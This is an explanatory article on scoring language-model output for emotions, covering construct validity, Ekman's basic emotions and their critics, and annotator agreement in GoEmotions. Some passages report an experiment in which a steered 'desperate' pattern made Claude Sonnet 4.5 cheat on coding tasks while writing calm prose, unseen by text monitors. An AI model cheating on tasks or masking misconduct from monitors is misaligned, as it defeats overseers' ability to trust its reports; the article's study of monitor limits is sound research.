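# Using basic-emotion categories to monitor what language models say

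## What an emotion monitor measures and how to judge it

An emotion monitor for a language model is a program that scores the model's written output for emotions such as anger and joy. Developers and researchers run these monitors on many conversations to learn how a model behaves when a task goes badly, or whether a new version sounds gloomier than the last. Each monitor uses a fixed list of emotion categories, called an emotion taxonomy. Many taxonomies start from the "basic emotions", a small group that some psychologists consider innate and universal, though others doubt that they form a natural set. The psychologist Paul Ekman's list has six: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise.

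### How a model comes to write emotional text

In pre-training, the first stage of its training, a language model processes an enormous quantity of text, much of it written by people, and learns to predict how a passage continues. Good prediction takes some grasp of psychology. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them believes and wants.

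Next, in post-training, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it to make the Assistant's lines more helpful and accurate. According to Marks and colleagues, the user then talks to a character whose lines the model writes, much as an author writes David's. They say they do not know how complete this account is. They also describe a rival view, in which the model has aims of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them.

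AI assistants often use emotional language. According to Marks and colleagues, Claude, Anthropic's assistant, expresses distress at repeated requests for harmful content and joy when it succeeds at difficult debugging, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has expressed panic while playing Pokémon. They know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards such language. They also note that some of Gemini's outbursts seem to hurt its performance, which makes it unlikely that Gemini was deliberately rewarded for them. They think the model uses this language because it predicts what a human in the Assistant's position would say. This explanation is reasonable, but they inferred it from the models' behavior.

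A monitor sends each reply to an emotion classifier, a program that scores the text for every category on the list, or to an LLM judge, a language model instructed to label the text. It uses a cut-off to convert scores into labels, then counts the labels over many transcripts. If 300 of 10,000 replies are labeled "sadness", the rate is 3 percent, and the operator can plot it weekly or set an alarm at, say, 5 percent.

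Companies already publish findings about their models' emotional tone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's pre-release tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes a model that expressed distress slightly less often during post-training than other recent models. In deployment, nearly all of its negative expressions came from failing at a task.

### Three things one label could describe

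Suppose a user asks an assistant to repair a program, and its first two attempts fail. The assistant replies, "I'm sorry, that is wrong again. I'm stuck, but I think I see a way through." A monitor labels this reply "frustration". What does the label describe?

The label "frustration" could describe the words. A reader who doesn't know where they came from may well hear frustration in "wrong again" and "stuck". This is expressed emotion, which is what a text conveys to a reader, whatever produced it. Anthropic's reports call it apparent affect. Evidence about expressed emotion comes from readers, so the label is correct if most of them hear frustration.

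The label could also be about a speaker. In the sample reply the speaker is the Assistant, but if the model wrote the same two sentences for a locksmith in a short story, the frustration would be the locksmith's. A speaker's words can also express a different emotion from the one the speaker feels. In the line "He said he was delighted, and his hands would not stop shaking", the man claims to be delighted but is frightened. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to discuss a character's beliefs and goals in this way, but much riskier to attribute them to the model that writes the character. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports a related distinction that researchers found inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has separate representations for the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's.

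The label could also describe the internal process that produced the words. Two models could write the sample reply word for word through different processes. Suppose the first has learned to produce the apology whenever a user reports an error. In the second, the reply comes with internal activity associated with desperation, which makes the model more likely to cheat on its next attempt. A classifier that receives only the text must give both replies the same score because its input is the same. "Frustration" correctly describes the words in both cases, but as a description of the process it is wrong about the first model and at best roughly right about the second.

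An experiment found the opposite mismatch. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports that artificially strengthening a "desperate" pattern inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 led to more cheating on programming tasks, in some cases with composed and methodical prose. A label of "calm" would have described that prose accurately. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports the two kinds of evidence under separate headings, "apparent affect" and "emotion probes". The probes take readings from internal activity.

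None of the three targets shows whether a model feels anything, even when readers agree about the words, the character is consistent, and an internal pattern changes what the model does. Anthropic states the same limit on its own findings.

### Construct validity

Researchers cannot measure anxiety or social class directly, as they can height, so they infer them from what they can observe. Psychologists call a property inferred this way a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct its users claim it captures.

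The idea took its standard form in the 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what a publisher should investigate before releasing a psychological test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained it with an invented example. Scores on a test X correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating from X without interpreting what X measures. It is not enough to show that X measures proneness to anxiety, since X might just as well measure academic ambition. Choosing between the two interpretations takes more evidence. If X also correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim, then anxiety fits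 the whole pattern and ambition does not.

Emotion monitors are in the same position. A developer might find that replies with a high "frustration" score tend to come shortly before the model abandons a task. The correlation would be just as useful if the score were called "score 4". Construct validity becomes an issue once the developer says the model was frustrated.

At that point it matters a good deal which of the three targets the developer has in mind. "One does not validate a test," Cronbach and Meehl write, "but only a principle for making inferences." They describe two users of a test of "aggressiveness". One means open assault, while the other also counts repressed hostility. Evidence that persuades the second user that the test works will persuade the first that it does not. Similarly, a study in which readers agree with a monitor's labels supports the monitor as a measure of expressed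 emotion but adds little support for it as a measure of internal process.

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, built on this position and treated validity as a property of what a score means, not of the test itself. He says a measure can fail in two ways. It can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or it can pick up something outside it, as when a history exam with difficult prose partly measures reading ability. Messick applies the word "score" to objects and institutions as well as people, so using his framework for a language model doesn't require treating the model as a person.

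*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a stricter standard, under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations alone cannot meet this standard. A text monitor offered as a measure of internal desperation would need evidence that changes in desperation change the score. In Anthropic's experiment, the model's text stayed composed while it cheated, which suggests that sometimes they do not. The standard is even harder to meet for claims about feeling, because the existence of the attribute is itself disputed.

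### Six questions for an emotion monitor

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), the computer scientists Jacobs and Wallach brought these ideas into computing and split them into separate tests. They insist that validity is a matter of degree. Six of their concerns, one of them broadened, become questions that a user can ask about an emotion monitor.

Content validity depends on whether the list covers the emotions that the text expresses. The sample reply is hard to file under one of Ekman's six, because "stuck" suggests frustration and "a way through" suggests hope, and neither is on the list. Sadness, anger and joy are all defensible but somewhat inaccurate. The Anthropic researchers who looked for emotion patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with 171 emotion words. A longer list is not necessarily better, but a short one can miss a kind of expression that occurs every day. When experts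 disagree about what a concept means, as they do with emotion, Jacobs and Wallach ask the designer at least to state which understanding the measure follows.

Reliability is the extent to which repeated ratings agree. Jacobs and Wallach concentrate on whether scores are stable over time, and give the example of a New York teacher whose official effectiveness score was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Emotion monitors also need agreement between annotators, the people who read texts and assign the labels from which classifiers learn. Jacobs and Wallach set this kind of agreement aside as less pressing for quantitative systems, but any disagreement in human labels carries over to a monitor trained on them.

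If the monitor uses an LLM judge, changes to the wording of the judge's prompt are another source of drift. Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, tried more than a thousand prompts for finding psychological constructs in text. Compared with an ineffective prompt, the best one improved agreement with human labels by as much as 22 percent for gratitude, a relatively easy construct, and 65 percent for one that takes more inference. Of the constructs they tested, gratitude is the closest to what an emotion monitor looks for. An operator who rewrites the judge's prompt in the middle of a series could therefore produce a jump in the chart even though the monitored model hasn't changed.

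A reliable classifier can still be invalid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of LLM judges, links reliability to random error and validity to systematic error. A classifier that labels every apology as sadness is reliable but not valid, because its errors are systematic.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. The natural comparison is with a new group of readers for expressed emotion, and with measurements from inside the model for internal process. The comparison is only as good as the second measure. Jacobs and Wallach warn that scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending will probably agree with other scores that also use arrests as a stand-in for crimes, and that this agreement does not expose their shared flaw. Two emotion classifiers trained on the same labels would likewise agree because they share those labels, even if the labels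 were wrong. Anglin and colleagues note that classifications by language models are usually checked against human labels, and that this check assumes the human labels are valid.

Discriminant validity is the degree to which a score is distinct from other things, such as politeness or topic. "I'm sorry" in the sample reply is at least partly good manners, and a faithful summary of an obituary will contain sad words whoever writes it. A rough calculation from Cronbach and Meehl puts a number on this problem. If a supposed test of creativity correlates at .40 with knowledge of arithmetic, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with arithmetic, then at least .40 squared, or 16 percent, of the reliable variation in the scores is irrelevant to creativity. The same calculation works for a "sadness" score and a count of polite apologies if we assume that polite apology and sadness are unrelated.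 They may be partly related, in which case some correlation is legitimate and the squared correlation overstates the contamination.

Task difficulty is a less obvious confounder. If negative expressions in deployment come almost entirely from failed tasks, as Anthropic found for its September 2026 model, a rising rate of expressed distress might mean only that users are bringing harder problems.

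An emotion monitor has predictive validity if its scores predict conduct, for example if transcripts with high fear scores contain more cheating or abandoned work than the rest. Developers can easily confuse this with a classifier's success at predicting the labels of texts it has not seen before, which Jacobs and Wallach explicitly treat as a separate matter. The evidence on conduct is mixed so far. Gemini's expressions of panic in Pokémon appear to go along with worse reasoning, which is encouraging for a text monitor, but such a monitor would miss a model that cheats while writing calmly. A monitor might therefore be useful for flagging visible cases, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

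The last question is what happens when people act on the scores. Messick counts consequences as part of construct validity and objects to treating them as a separate type, while Jacobs and Wallach list "consequential validity" as one aspect among seven. The two views differ little in practice. Messick's main concern is whether a bad outcome comes from a defect in the measurement. That is the case if a company delays a release because its monitor mislabeled apologies as distress, but not if the label was accurate and the delay was bad policy. People also adapt to being scored. Some schools held accountable for teacher-effectiveness scores manipulated them, and teachers began to teach to the test. The easiest way to lower a score that depends on words is to change the words, so a developer who trains a model until its distress score falls may be doing something similar.

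## Where the categories come from and why psychologists dispute them

Ekman's six emotions come from research on human facial expressions. A developer who uses them to label text relies on a theory of what emotions are and on experiments that psychologists have argued about for decades.

### Basic emotion theory

The American psychologist Silvan Tomkins laid the groundwork in the early 1960s, when he proposed that humans have a limited number of inborn "affects". His nine included interest, shame and "dissmell", a reaction to bad smells. Tomkins advised two other psychologists, Ekman and Carroll Izard, on studies of whether people in different cultures read faces alike, and told neither about the other. Ekman (1993) recalls this as an unwelcome surprise, but thinks it helped the science by producing independent replications. Ekman and Izard ran their studies independently, but Tomkins had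 helped design both, so the studies could easily share a flaw.

In *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, Ekman (1992) sets out the position at length, while calling it "more of a research agenda than a theory". He first believed that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant captured the differences among emotions, and that people learn from their culture what an expression means, but his results changed his mind. He uses "basic" to mean that emotions are separate and differ in important ways, and that evolution shaped them to deal with "fundamental life-tasks" such as facing danger or suffering a loss. He points out that one can accept that emotions are separate without accepting that evolution shaped them, since even a universal expression could come from something that every human learns.

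Ekman lists nine characteristics of basic emotions: a distinctive universal signal, presence in other primates, distinctive physiology, universal kinds of trigger, coherence among the responses, quick onset, brief duration, automatic appraisal, and unbidden occurrence. He treats each emotion as a family of related states. He and his colleague Wallace Friesen described more than 60 expressions of anger, all with lowered brows, raised upper eyelids and tightened lips. Ekman holds that a family's core elements are present in every instance, and he does not think the boundaries between families are fuzzy.

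He considers facial expressions the strongest evidence, and calls that evidence robust for anger, fear, enjoyment, sadness and disgust. It was less firm for surprise, which people in one of two preliterate cultures did not distinguish from fear.

Other theorists drew up different lists, such as Robert Plutchik's from 1980, which has eight emotions: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. He arranged them in a wheel and treated further emotions as blends of the eight, an idea that Ekman sets aside in his 1992 paper. The choice of list affects what a monitor reports. In the sample reply, "I think I see a way through" could count as anticipation on Plutchik's list, but the nearest label on Ekman's is probably joy.

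### How the face-matching experiments worked

In the standard procedure, a researcher selects photographs of people posing expressions and shows them to observers, who pick the best match for each from a short list of emotion words. The researcher then compares the share of observers who picked the predicted word with the share expected from guessing, which is about 17 percent for a list of six words.

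Ekman, Sorenson and Friesen reported in 1969 that observers in both literate and preliterate cultures chose the predicted emotions, though agreement was higher in the literate cultures. The preliterate observers were Sadong people in Borneo and Fore people in New Guinea, some of whom answered in Pidgin and others in Fore. A textbook chapter, *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, reprints the results. The table below gives the percentage of observers who chose the predicted word or, where more observers chose a different word, that word and its percentage.

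| Face shown | United States | Japan | Fore (Pidgin) | Fore (own language) | Sadong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97 | 87 | 99 | 82 | 92 |
| Fear | 88 | 71 | 46 | 54 | 40 |
| Disgust or contempt | 82 | 82 | 29 | 44 | sadness, 26 |
| Anger | 69 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Surprise | 91 | 87 | 38 | 45 | 36 |
| Sadness | 73 | 74 | 55 | anger, 56 | 52 |

Agreement on happiness was high everywhere. The Fore and Sadong chose the expected emotion for most other faces more often than chance but much less often than the Americans, and most of the Fore who answered in their own language called the sad face angry.

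For a study published in 1971, Ekman and Friesen looked for Fore people who could not have learned the expressions from films or magazines, and replaced the word list with stories. According to *Ekman & Friesen (1971) Critique*, a member of the South Fore read each story aloud, and the participant picked the face that fitted it. A researcher recorded the answers with their face turned away to avoid giving hints. In the sadness story, a person's child had died and they felt very sad. In the much longer fear story, someone was alone in a house with no knife, axe or bow, and a wild pig was standing in the doorway.

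Adults chose among three photographs, so guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. They picked the happy face 86 to 100 percent of the time and the angry face 82 to 87 percent. They picked the fearful face 87 percent of the time when the other two faces showed sadness and disgust, but 48 percent when they showed surprise and happiness, and 28 percent, which is below chance, when they showed surprise and sadness. Children scored higher on the whole, and the textbook chapter treats this as further support for an evolved ability. But the children chose between only two photographs, and none of their fear trials included a surprised face.

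Ekman also asked Fore people to pose the face they would make in such a story, and showed videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students. According to *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), the students identified happiness 73 percent of the time, sadness 68, anger 51, disgust 46, surprise 27 and fear 18. A recent review, *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, still summarizes this as recognition "with high accuracy", but that description fits at most the results for happiness and sadness.

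### What changes when people answer freely

The psychologist James Russell published the best-known critique, *Is there universal recognition of emotion from facial expression?*, in 1994. He questioned the use of forced-choice answers, showing every face to the same observers, and the preselected photographs of posed expressions. A forced choice can inflate agreement in at least two ways. Observers who have already used "happy" and "sad" can label an unfamiliar face by elimination. They can also use a general impression of the face to rule out some of the words. *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies* (Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with six words: happy, surprised, afraid, angry, disgusted and sad. An observer who sees only that a face is unpleasant and agitated can narrow these to afraid, angry and disgusted, which raises the chance of a correct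 guess from one in six to one in three.

Ekman replied that Russell had misrepresented what universality means, and presented new data that he believed settled the forced-choice question. Izard's findings also supported Ekman, since people from different cultures still agreed on most emotions when they chose their own words. But Izard studied literate societies, where people may have learned the expressions from shared media. Sorenson, who had worked with Ekman on the 1969 study, later let people in isolated societies label faces freely and did not find the universal pattern.

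*Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal* (Gendron, Roberson and colleagues, 2014) directly tested the effect of emotion words. It compared 54 Himba, members of a largely seminomadic herding people in northwestern Namibia, with visitors to the Boston Museum of Science. Each participant sorted 36 photographs into piles so that everyone in a pile felt the same emotion. The photographs showed six people, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. Some participants sorted freely, while others first heard words for these six states in their own language and were regularly reminded of them as they sorted.

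Without the words, the Himba put smiling faces together and wide-eyed faces together, but did not separate scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses. They mostly described their piles as actions, such as laughing or looking at something. They used fewer than one emotion word each on average, while the Americans used more than four. The Americans did not reproduce Ekman's categories perfectly either, because they mixed sad and disgusted faces unless they had heard the words. On a score of how consistently the piles matched the intended emotions, the Americans averaged 67 percent and the Himba 50.

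These results are less decisive than the paper's title suggests. Across both groups, hearing the words raised consistency only from 54 to 59 percent, a difference just short of statistical significance. The Himba's smiling and wide-eyed piles are also what basic emotion theory predicts for happiness and fear. Gendron and colleagues suggest that the Himba may have noticed pleasantness and agitation instead, but concede that they cannot tell which. The set contained no surprised faces, and its only positive faces were the happy ones.

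Crivelli and colleagues kept the forced-choice format, which should have favored Ekman, and still found weak agreement. Two of them learned the local languages, showed children and adolescents six faces, and asked them to point to the person who felt a given emotion. Spanish children gave the predicted answer on 83 to 100 percent of trials. In the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, the figure was 58 percent for happiness and between 7 and 46 percent for the other emotions. On Matemo Island in Mozambique, it was 56 percent for happiness and 22 to 53 percent for the rest. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* also reports little evidence, from two studies in Tanzania, that emotion perception is universal.

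Ekman classifies the wide-eyed, gasping face as an expression of fear, but Trobrianders consistently read it as a sign that the person intends to attack, as *Universality Reconsidered* (Gendron, Crivelli and Barrett, 2018) points out.

How much these results damage the theory depends on how much agreement it requires. One proposed standard for strong support is 70 to 90 percent agreement, which only happiness has met with any consistency in small-scale societies. Ekman asked for agreement above chance, and many of the results still meet that standard. But observers who recognize only pleasantness and agitation would often meet it too.

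Psychologists have a similar dispute about voices. Ekman and three colleagues concluded in 2010 that Himba and British listeners recognize the same emotions in nonverbal sounds. Gendron and colleagues (2015) found that Himba listeners could tell positive sounds from negative ones but did not sort them into the expected emotions. Ekman's group replied that a reanalysis of its own data ruled out the possibility that its listeners had only told positive sounds from negative ones.

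Many specialists still agree with Ekman. In a survey he published in 2016, a large majority of emotion researchers endorsed universality. He collected the answers in 2014, before the Trobriand, Mozambican and Hadza results appeared, so the survey is a poor guide to how researchers weigh that evidence now.

### Whether people make these faces when they feel the emotion

Observers can agree that a scowl means anger even when the person scowling isn't angry, so Barrett and colleagues also reviewed studies in which researchers provoked an emotion and watched the face. In a statistical summary of 76 such studies, with 4,487 participants, the expected expression appeared in 22 percent of emotional episodes on average, and in 11 to 35 percent for individual emotions. Few of the studies recorded how often the same expression appeared without the emotion, so it is largely unknown how specific a scowl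 is to anger.

Ekman (1999) argued in *Facial expressions* that only the Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes, goes with actual enjoyment. Yet in one study of judo fighters who had just won their matches, only 8 of 55 smiled this way, and all 8 did so while interacting with other people. Professional actors don't consistently produce the expected expressions either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* reports that, of 13 emotion categories, actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability.

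Barrett and colleagues accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they consider the link too weak to justify inferring a person's emotion from the face. They also found no bodily changes that reliably identify an emotion. In anger, for instance, the electrical conductance of the skin can rise, fall or stay the same.

Defenders of basic emotions attribute much of this variation to self-control and "display rules", the social norms about which emotions to show. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any missing scowl can be explained as a suppressed one. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* offers a better defense, which is that an emotion can evolve without a universal facial expression because showing it is not always an advantage. Jealousy and regret, for example,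 seem to have no distinctive expression. If this is right, the weak facial evidence does not refute the idea that emotions evolved, but it does undermine what Ekman thought was the best evidence for his particular list.

### Rival accounts

Russell's alternative, the circumplex model, replaces categories with two dimensions: valence, or how pleasant a state is, and arousal, or how activated it is. Plotted on these axes, emotions form a rough circle. Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, contentment is pleasant and low, and sadness is unpleasant and low. These dimensions have held up better across cultures than the categories. Gendron, Crivelli and Barrett note that Himba, Hadza and Trobriand participants rarely confused pleasant with unpleasant faces, and that Trobrianders rated valence and arousal much as Americans did, though the two groups disagreed about emotions. But the two dimensions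 capture less detail than categories do. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so a monitor that reported only valence and arousal could hardly distinguish a frightened reply from a furious one.

In her theory of constructed emotion, Barrett tries to explain how people get from such broad feelings to particular emotions. She argues that the brain constantly predicts what is happening in the body and the surroundings, and interprets it using concepts learned from experience and culture. Someone who meets a snake feels unpleasant agitation, and the brain categorizes the whole situation as fear. A basic emotion theorist would say instead that the snake sets off a dedicated fear response. Barrett compares emotions to colors, which people see as distinct bands although wavelengths vary continuously. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp rejected this account and argued for seven primary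 emotional systems in the brain.

Appraisal theories start from how a person evaluates an event: whether it helps or blocks a goal, who caused it, and whether anything can be done. According to *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019), these theories predict that particular appraisals produce particular parts of an expression, and that observers infer the appraisals first and the emotion category second. In the sample reply, "Wrong again" indicates a blocked goal, "I'm sorry" indicates acceptance of responsibility, and "I see a way through" indicates an expectation of improvement. A monitor could score these three evaluations separately without having to classify the reply as frustration or hope.

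Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner keep the idea of emotion categories but use a longer list. In 2017 they analyzed people's responses to 2,185 short videos and identified 27 varieties of emotional experience, which blend into one another instead of having the clear boundaries Ekman expected. Later studies by Cowen and his collaborators found 28 categories in facial expressions, 24 in nonverbal vocal sounds and 12 in the tone of speech. This work addresses the complaint that six categories are too few, but it does less to meet Barrett's objections. She and her colleagues found too few studies of spontaneous expressions of the additional emotions to judge how reliable or specific those expressions are. The differing totals also suggest that the number of categories depends on the medium, which is a reason for caution about applying them to text.

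### From faces to text

For *GoEmotions*, Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues (2020) labeled 58,000 Reddit comments with 27 emotions or "neutral". The team, which included Cowen, knew of no research that had identified the principal emotion categories for text. They therefore considered emotions that researchers had called basic in video and speech, and that they could assume also applied to text. They also adapted the list to the material, using a pilot in which raters could suggest their own labels.

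The researchers tested whether the raters' judgments distinguished the 27 emotions, and found that all 27 dimensions were statistically significant. An earlier study of speech had found this for only 12 of 30 categories. The result gives some support to the longer list, and unlike the face studies, it concerns text. But the raters were using categories the researchers had given them, which raises a problem similar to Russell's complaint about forced choice. The largest clusters of emotions in the same data also separated positive from negative, as a supporter of the circumplex would expect.

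Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) also borrowed Ekman's six emotions in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They altered a model's internal activity to push its output toward each emotion, and asked 190 people how strongly they perceived that emotion in the text. They chose Ekman's set partly because most available training datasets use it, but concede that it derives from studies of faces and that little is known about how people perceive emotion in text. On a scale of effect size from 0 to 1, steering had a large effect for disgust (0.62) and fear (0.54), but almost none for surprise (0.04). The technique may work badly for surprise, or surprise, which has a vivid stereotypical face, may have no equally recognizable form in prose.

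According to basic emotion theory, certain facial movements are evolved signals common to all humans. Writers, however, learn their words from other people, and they can use them to name an emotion, explain it, deny it or attribute it to someone else. Even if people everywhere agreed on what a scowl means, we would therefore learn little about whether readers can recognize anger in a paragraph. For the same reason, the Himba results do not show that readers can't. English-speaking readers of English text already share a vocabulary of emotion with the writer, whereas the Himba participants and the researchers did not share one.

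### If the theory is true, and if it is false

If basic emotion theory is true, anger and fear are natural kinds, which means that, like gold, they exist whether or not anyone has named them. So when a monitor labels a person's message "anger", there is a definite state that the person either is or is not in. We would still need separate evidence that the person's words indicate that state.

The theory supports much weaker conclusions about language models. Ekman describes states that evolved to help organisms deal with urgent situations and that have a distinctive physiology and counterparts in other primates. A language model learned to write about fear without a body or that evolutionary history. Ekman's criteria give no reason to think a reply labeled "fear" comes from a state of fear. They do not rule out a process with a similar role, but a developer would have to look for it inside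 the model.

If the theory is false, developers lose the main scientific argument for choosing Ekman's six emotions over some other list. They also lose a reason to assume that all replies labeled "anger" have something in common beneath the wording. But the labels may still be useful. Film genres are not natural kinds, yet viewers mostly agree on which films are comedies, and a studio can count how many it releases. Similarly, "frustration" can describe "I'm stuck" well even if frustration is not a natural kind. A developer would then have to defend the list on practical grounds, by showing that it covers what models actually write and that different readers apply it the same way.

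## How human readers produce the labels and why they disagree

A developer can give several people the same texts to label and see whether they apply a list of emotions the same way. GoEmotions, the collection of Reddit comments introduced above, is one of the main sources of such labels. It includes each rater's individual choices, so other researchers have been able to examine where the raters disagreed.

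### How the GoEmotions team collected its labels

Demszky and colleagues built GoEmotions from Reddit comments posted between 2005 and January 2019. They kept comments of 3 to 30 tokens (words and punctuation marks). They removed the most offensive material but left in vulgar comments, which they considered central to learning about negative emotions. A small model trained on a pilot batch then predicted the emotion in each remaining comment, and the team discarded many comments from the most common categories. The frequencies of emotions in GoEmotions therefore differ from those on Reddit. Even after this balancing, admiration was 30 times as common as grief.

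Demszky and colleagues settled on their list of emotions after two pilot rounds covering about 5,000 comments. They dropped boredom, doubt, indifference, calmness and "heartbroken" because raters seldom chose them or had trouble agreeing on them, and added six others, including disappointment, relief and remorse. They acknowledge that this selection partly explains the agreement in their final data. It also leaves the list without labels for calm or frustrated replies, which matters for monitoring a language model.

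In the main round, three people from a pool of 82 raters, all native English speakers from India, labeled each comment. They saw it without its author, forum or surrounding conversation. The team asked them to choose all the emotions, from a list of 27, that they were reasonably confident the writer expressed. Raters who weren't sure of any emotion chose "neutral", and they could tick a box if a comment was especially hard to label. When the first three raters had no label in common, the team added two more raters.

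Nobody asked the commenters what they had felt, so the labels are evidence of expressed emotion as these particular readers perceived it.

### How far the raters agreed

At least two raters shared a label on 94 percent of the comments, and at least three did on 31 percent. The first figure overstates agreement because it includes matches on "neutral" and matches that appeared only after the extra raters joined. Going from three raters to five increases the number of pairs who might agree from three to ten. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, reexamined the individual choices and found that all raters picked the same emotion for only 13.6 percent of comments. They agreed partly on 80.0 percent, and no two raters shared a label on 6.3 percent.

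Percentages like these also ignore luck, which Cohen's kappa takes into account. Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 texts. Each marks "fear" on 50 of them, and 20 of those texts are the same. Both annotators say yes to 20 texts and no to 920, so they agree on 940 texts, or 94 percent. (The match with the GoEmotions figure is a coincidence.) But they would also have agreed on most texts if each had scattered 50 marks at random. The chance that both mark a given text is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, and the chance that neither does is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025. Together these make 90.5 percent. Kappa divides the actual improvement over chance by the largest possible improvement:

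(0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095 ≈ 0.37

If the annotators had never marked the same text, their raw agreement would still have been 90 percent, but kappa would have been slightly below zero.

For GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues picked two ratings at random for each comment and calculated kappa for every emotion. The value for fear, 0.394, is close to the invented example. Gratitude (0.749) and love (0.555) had the highest values, and grief (0.095) and nervousness (0.144) the lowest. *Emo Pillars* (2025) compares the average over the 27 emotions, 0.293, with the 0.365 that annotators reached on another fine-grained dataset. Raters agreed more than they would have by chance, but not enough for one rater's labels to substitute well for another's.

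Agreement was highest for emotions that have their own vocabulary. "Thanks" strongly signals gratitude and "lol" amusement, but few words clearly signal grief or nervousness. Demszky and colleagues suggest that readers may need more context to recognize such emotions. In the sample reply, "I'm sorry" would probably count as remorse (agreement 0.358) and "a way through" as optimism (0.300). "I'm stuck", the phrase that would interest a developer most, would have to go under something like annoyance (0.192) or disappointment (0.184), so raters are likely to label it least consistently.

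The team argues that its labels are valid because all 27 dimensions were statistically significant in the test mentioned earlier. The researchers set one rater aside and split the other raters' judgments of the same comments into two random halves. They looked for combinations of labels that rose and fell together in both halves, then checked whether the judgments of the rater they had set aside followed the same combinations. They repeated this for every rater. The result means that raters did not treat any label as a duplicate of the others.

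This is good evidence that the list is not needlessly long, but weaker evidence that the labels are right. A statistically significant difference can still be small, and this result is compatible with a kappa of 0.19 for annoyance. The test also compares raters only with one another, so if they all misread a joke the same way, the mistake would count as agreement.

### What the disagreements consist of

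Kappa measures how much annotators disagree but doesn't show what form the disagreement takes. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) looked for patterns in the individual annotations from three datasets.

The annotation began with Ernest Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*, divided into 1,677 passages of about a sentence each. Three annotators (A1, A2 and A3) read the whole book and then gave each passage up to three of Plutchik's eight emotions. Their labels agreed only weakly, even though all three were women in their mid-twenties, native English speakers and members of the same research group. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa that can handle more than two annotators, ranged from 0.09 for trust to 0.28 for sadness.

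The researchers then looked for similar patterns in GoEmotions and in the English part of BRIGHTER, a multilingual dataset. In BRIGHTER, 5 to 30 people rated each text for six emotions on a scale from 0 to 3.

**Overlapping categories.** A1 and A3 chose the same first emotion for 42 percent of the Hemingway passages but shared at least one emotion for 62 percent, so they partly agreed on many of the passages where their first choices differed. The rest of their disagreement followed a pattern. When A1 chose anger, A3 chose disgust 2.41 times as often as she usually did, and when A1 chose fear, A3 chose anticipation 1.52 times as often.

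Both annotators combined anger and disgust in their own labels more often than chance would predict, so they seem to have found the two emotions compatible. Each combined fear and anticipation less often than chance. These two look like alternative descriptions of the same thing, since a reader can take approaching danger as either frightening or expected. In BRIGHTER, raters often combined happiness with "social warmth" but seldom with sadness, so its categories were not independent either.

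Some raters evidently need less evidence than others before they add an emotion label. Researchers can study individual habits in GoEmotions because they can follow each rater across many comments. Öhman and colleagues compared the number of labels each rater chose with the number other raters chose for the same comments. Of the 76 raters with enough data, half were within about 0.12 labels of the others, but one chose almost two extra labels per comment.

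Raters also differed in how they separated neighboring emotions. The researchers examined six pairs, such as anger and annoyance, or fear and nervousness, after adjusting for how many labels each rater used in general. A rater could merge one pair more than expected and keep another unusually separate. Two people could therefore understand a comment the same way and still label it differently, because they disagree about where annoyance ends and anger begins.

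A2 labeled only 184 of the 1,677 Hemingway passages and left the rest blank. Öhman and colleagues measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how well two sets of yes-or-no labels match. A1 and A2 score 0.08 if a blank counts as "no emotion", and 0.39 on the 184 passages that A2 labeled. This increase shouldn't be credited entirely to removing the blanks, because A1 and A3 also agreed better on those passages, scoring 0.49 instead of 0.38. A2 may have picked easier passages.

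GoEmotions has a milder version of the problem. Raters marked 1.6 percent of their judgments as very unclear, but the rate for individual raters ranged from zero to about 12.6 percent. Finding a comment too unclear to label is different from judging it free of emotion, so an analyst who records both answers as zero creates disagreement that the raters never expressed.

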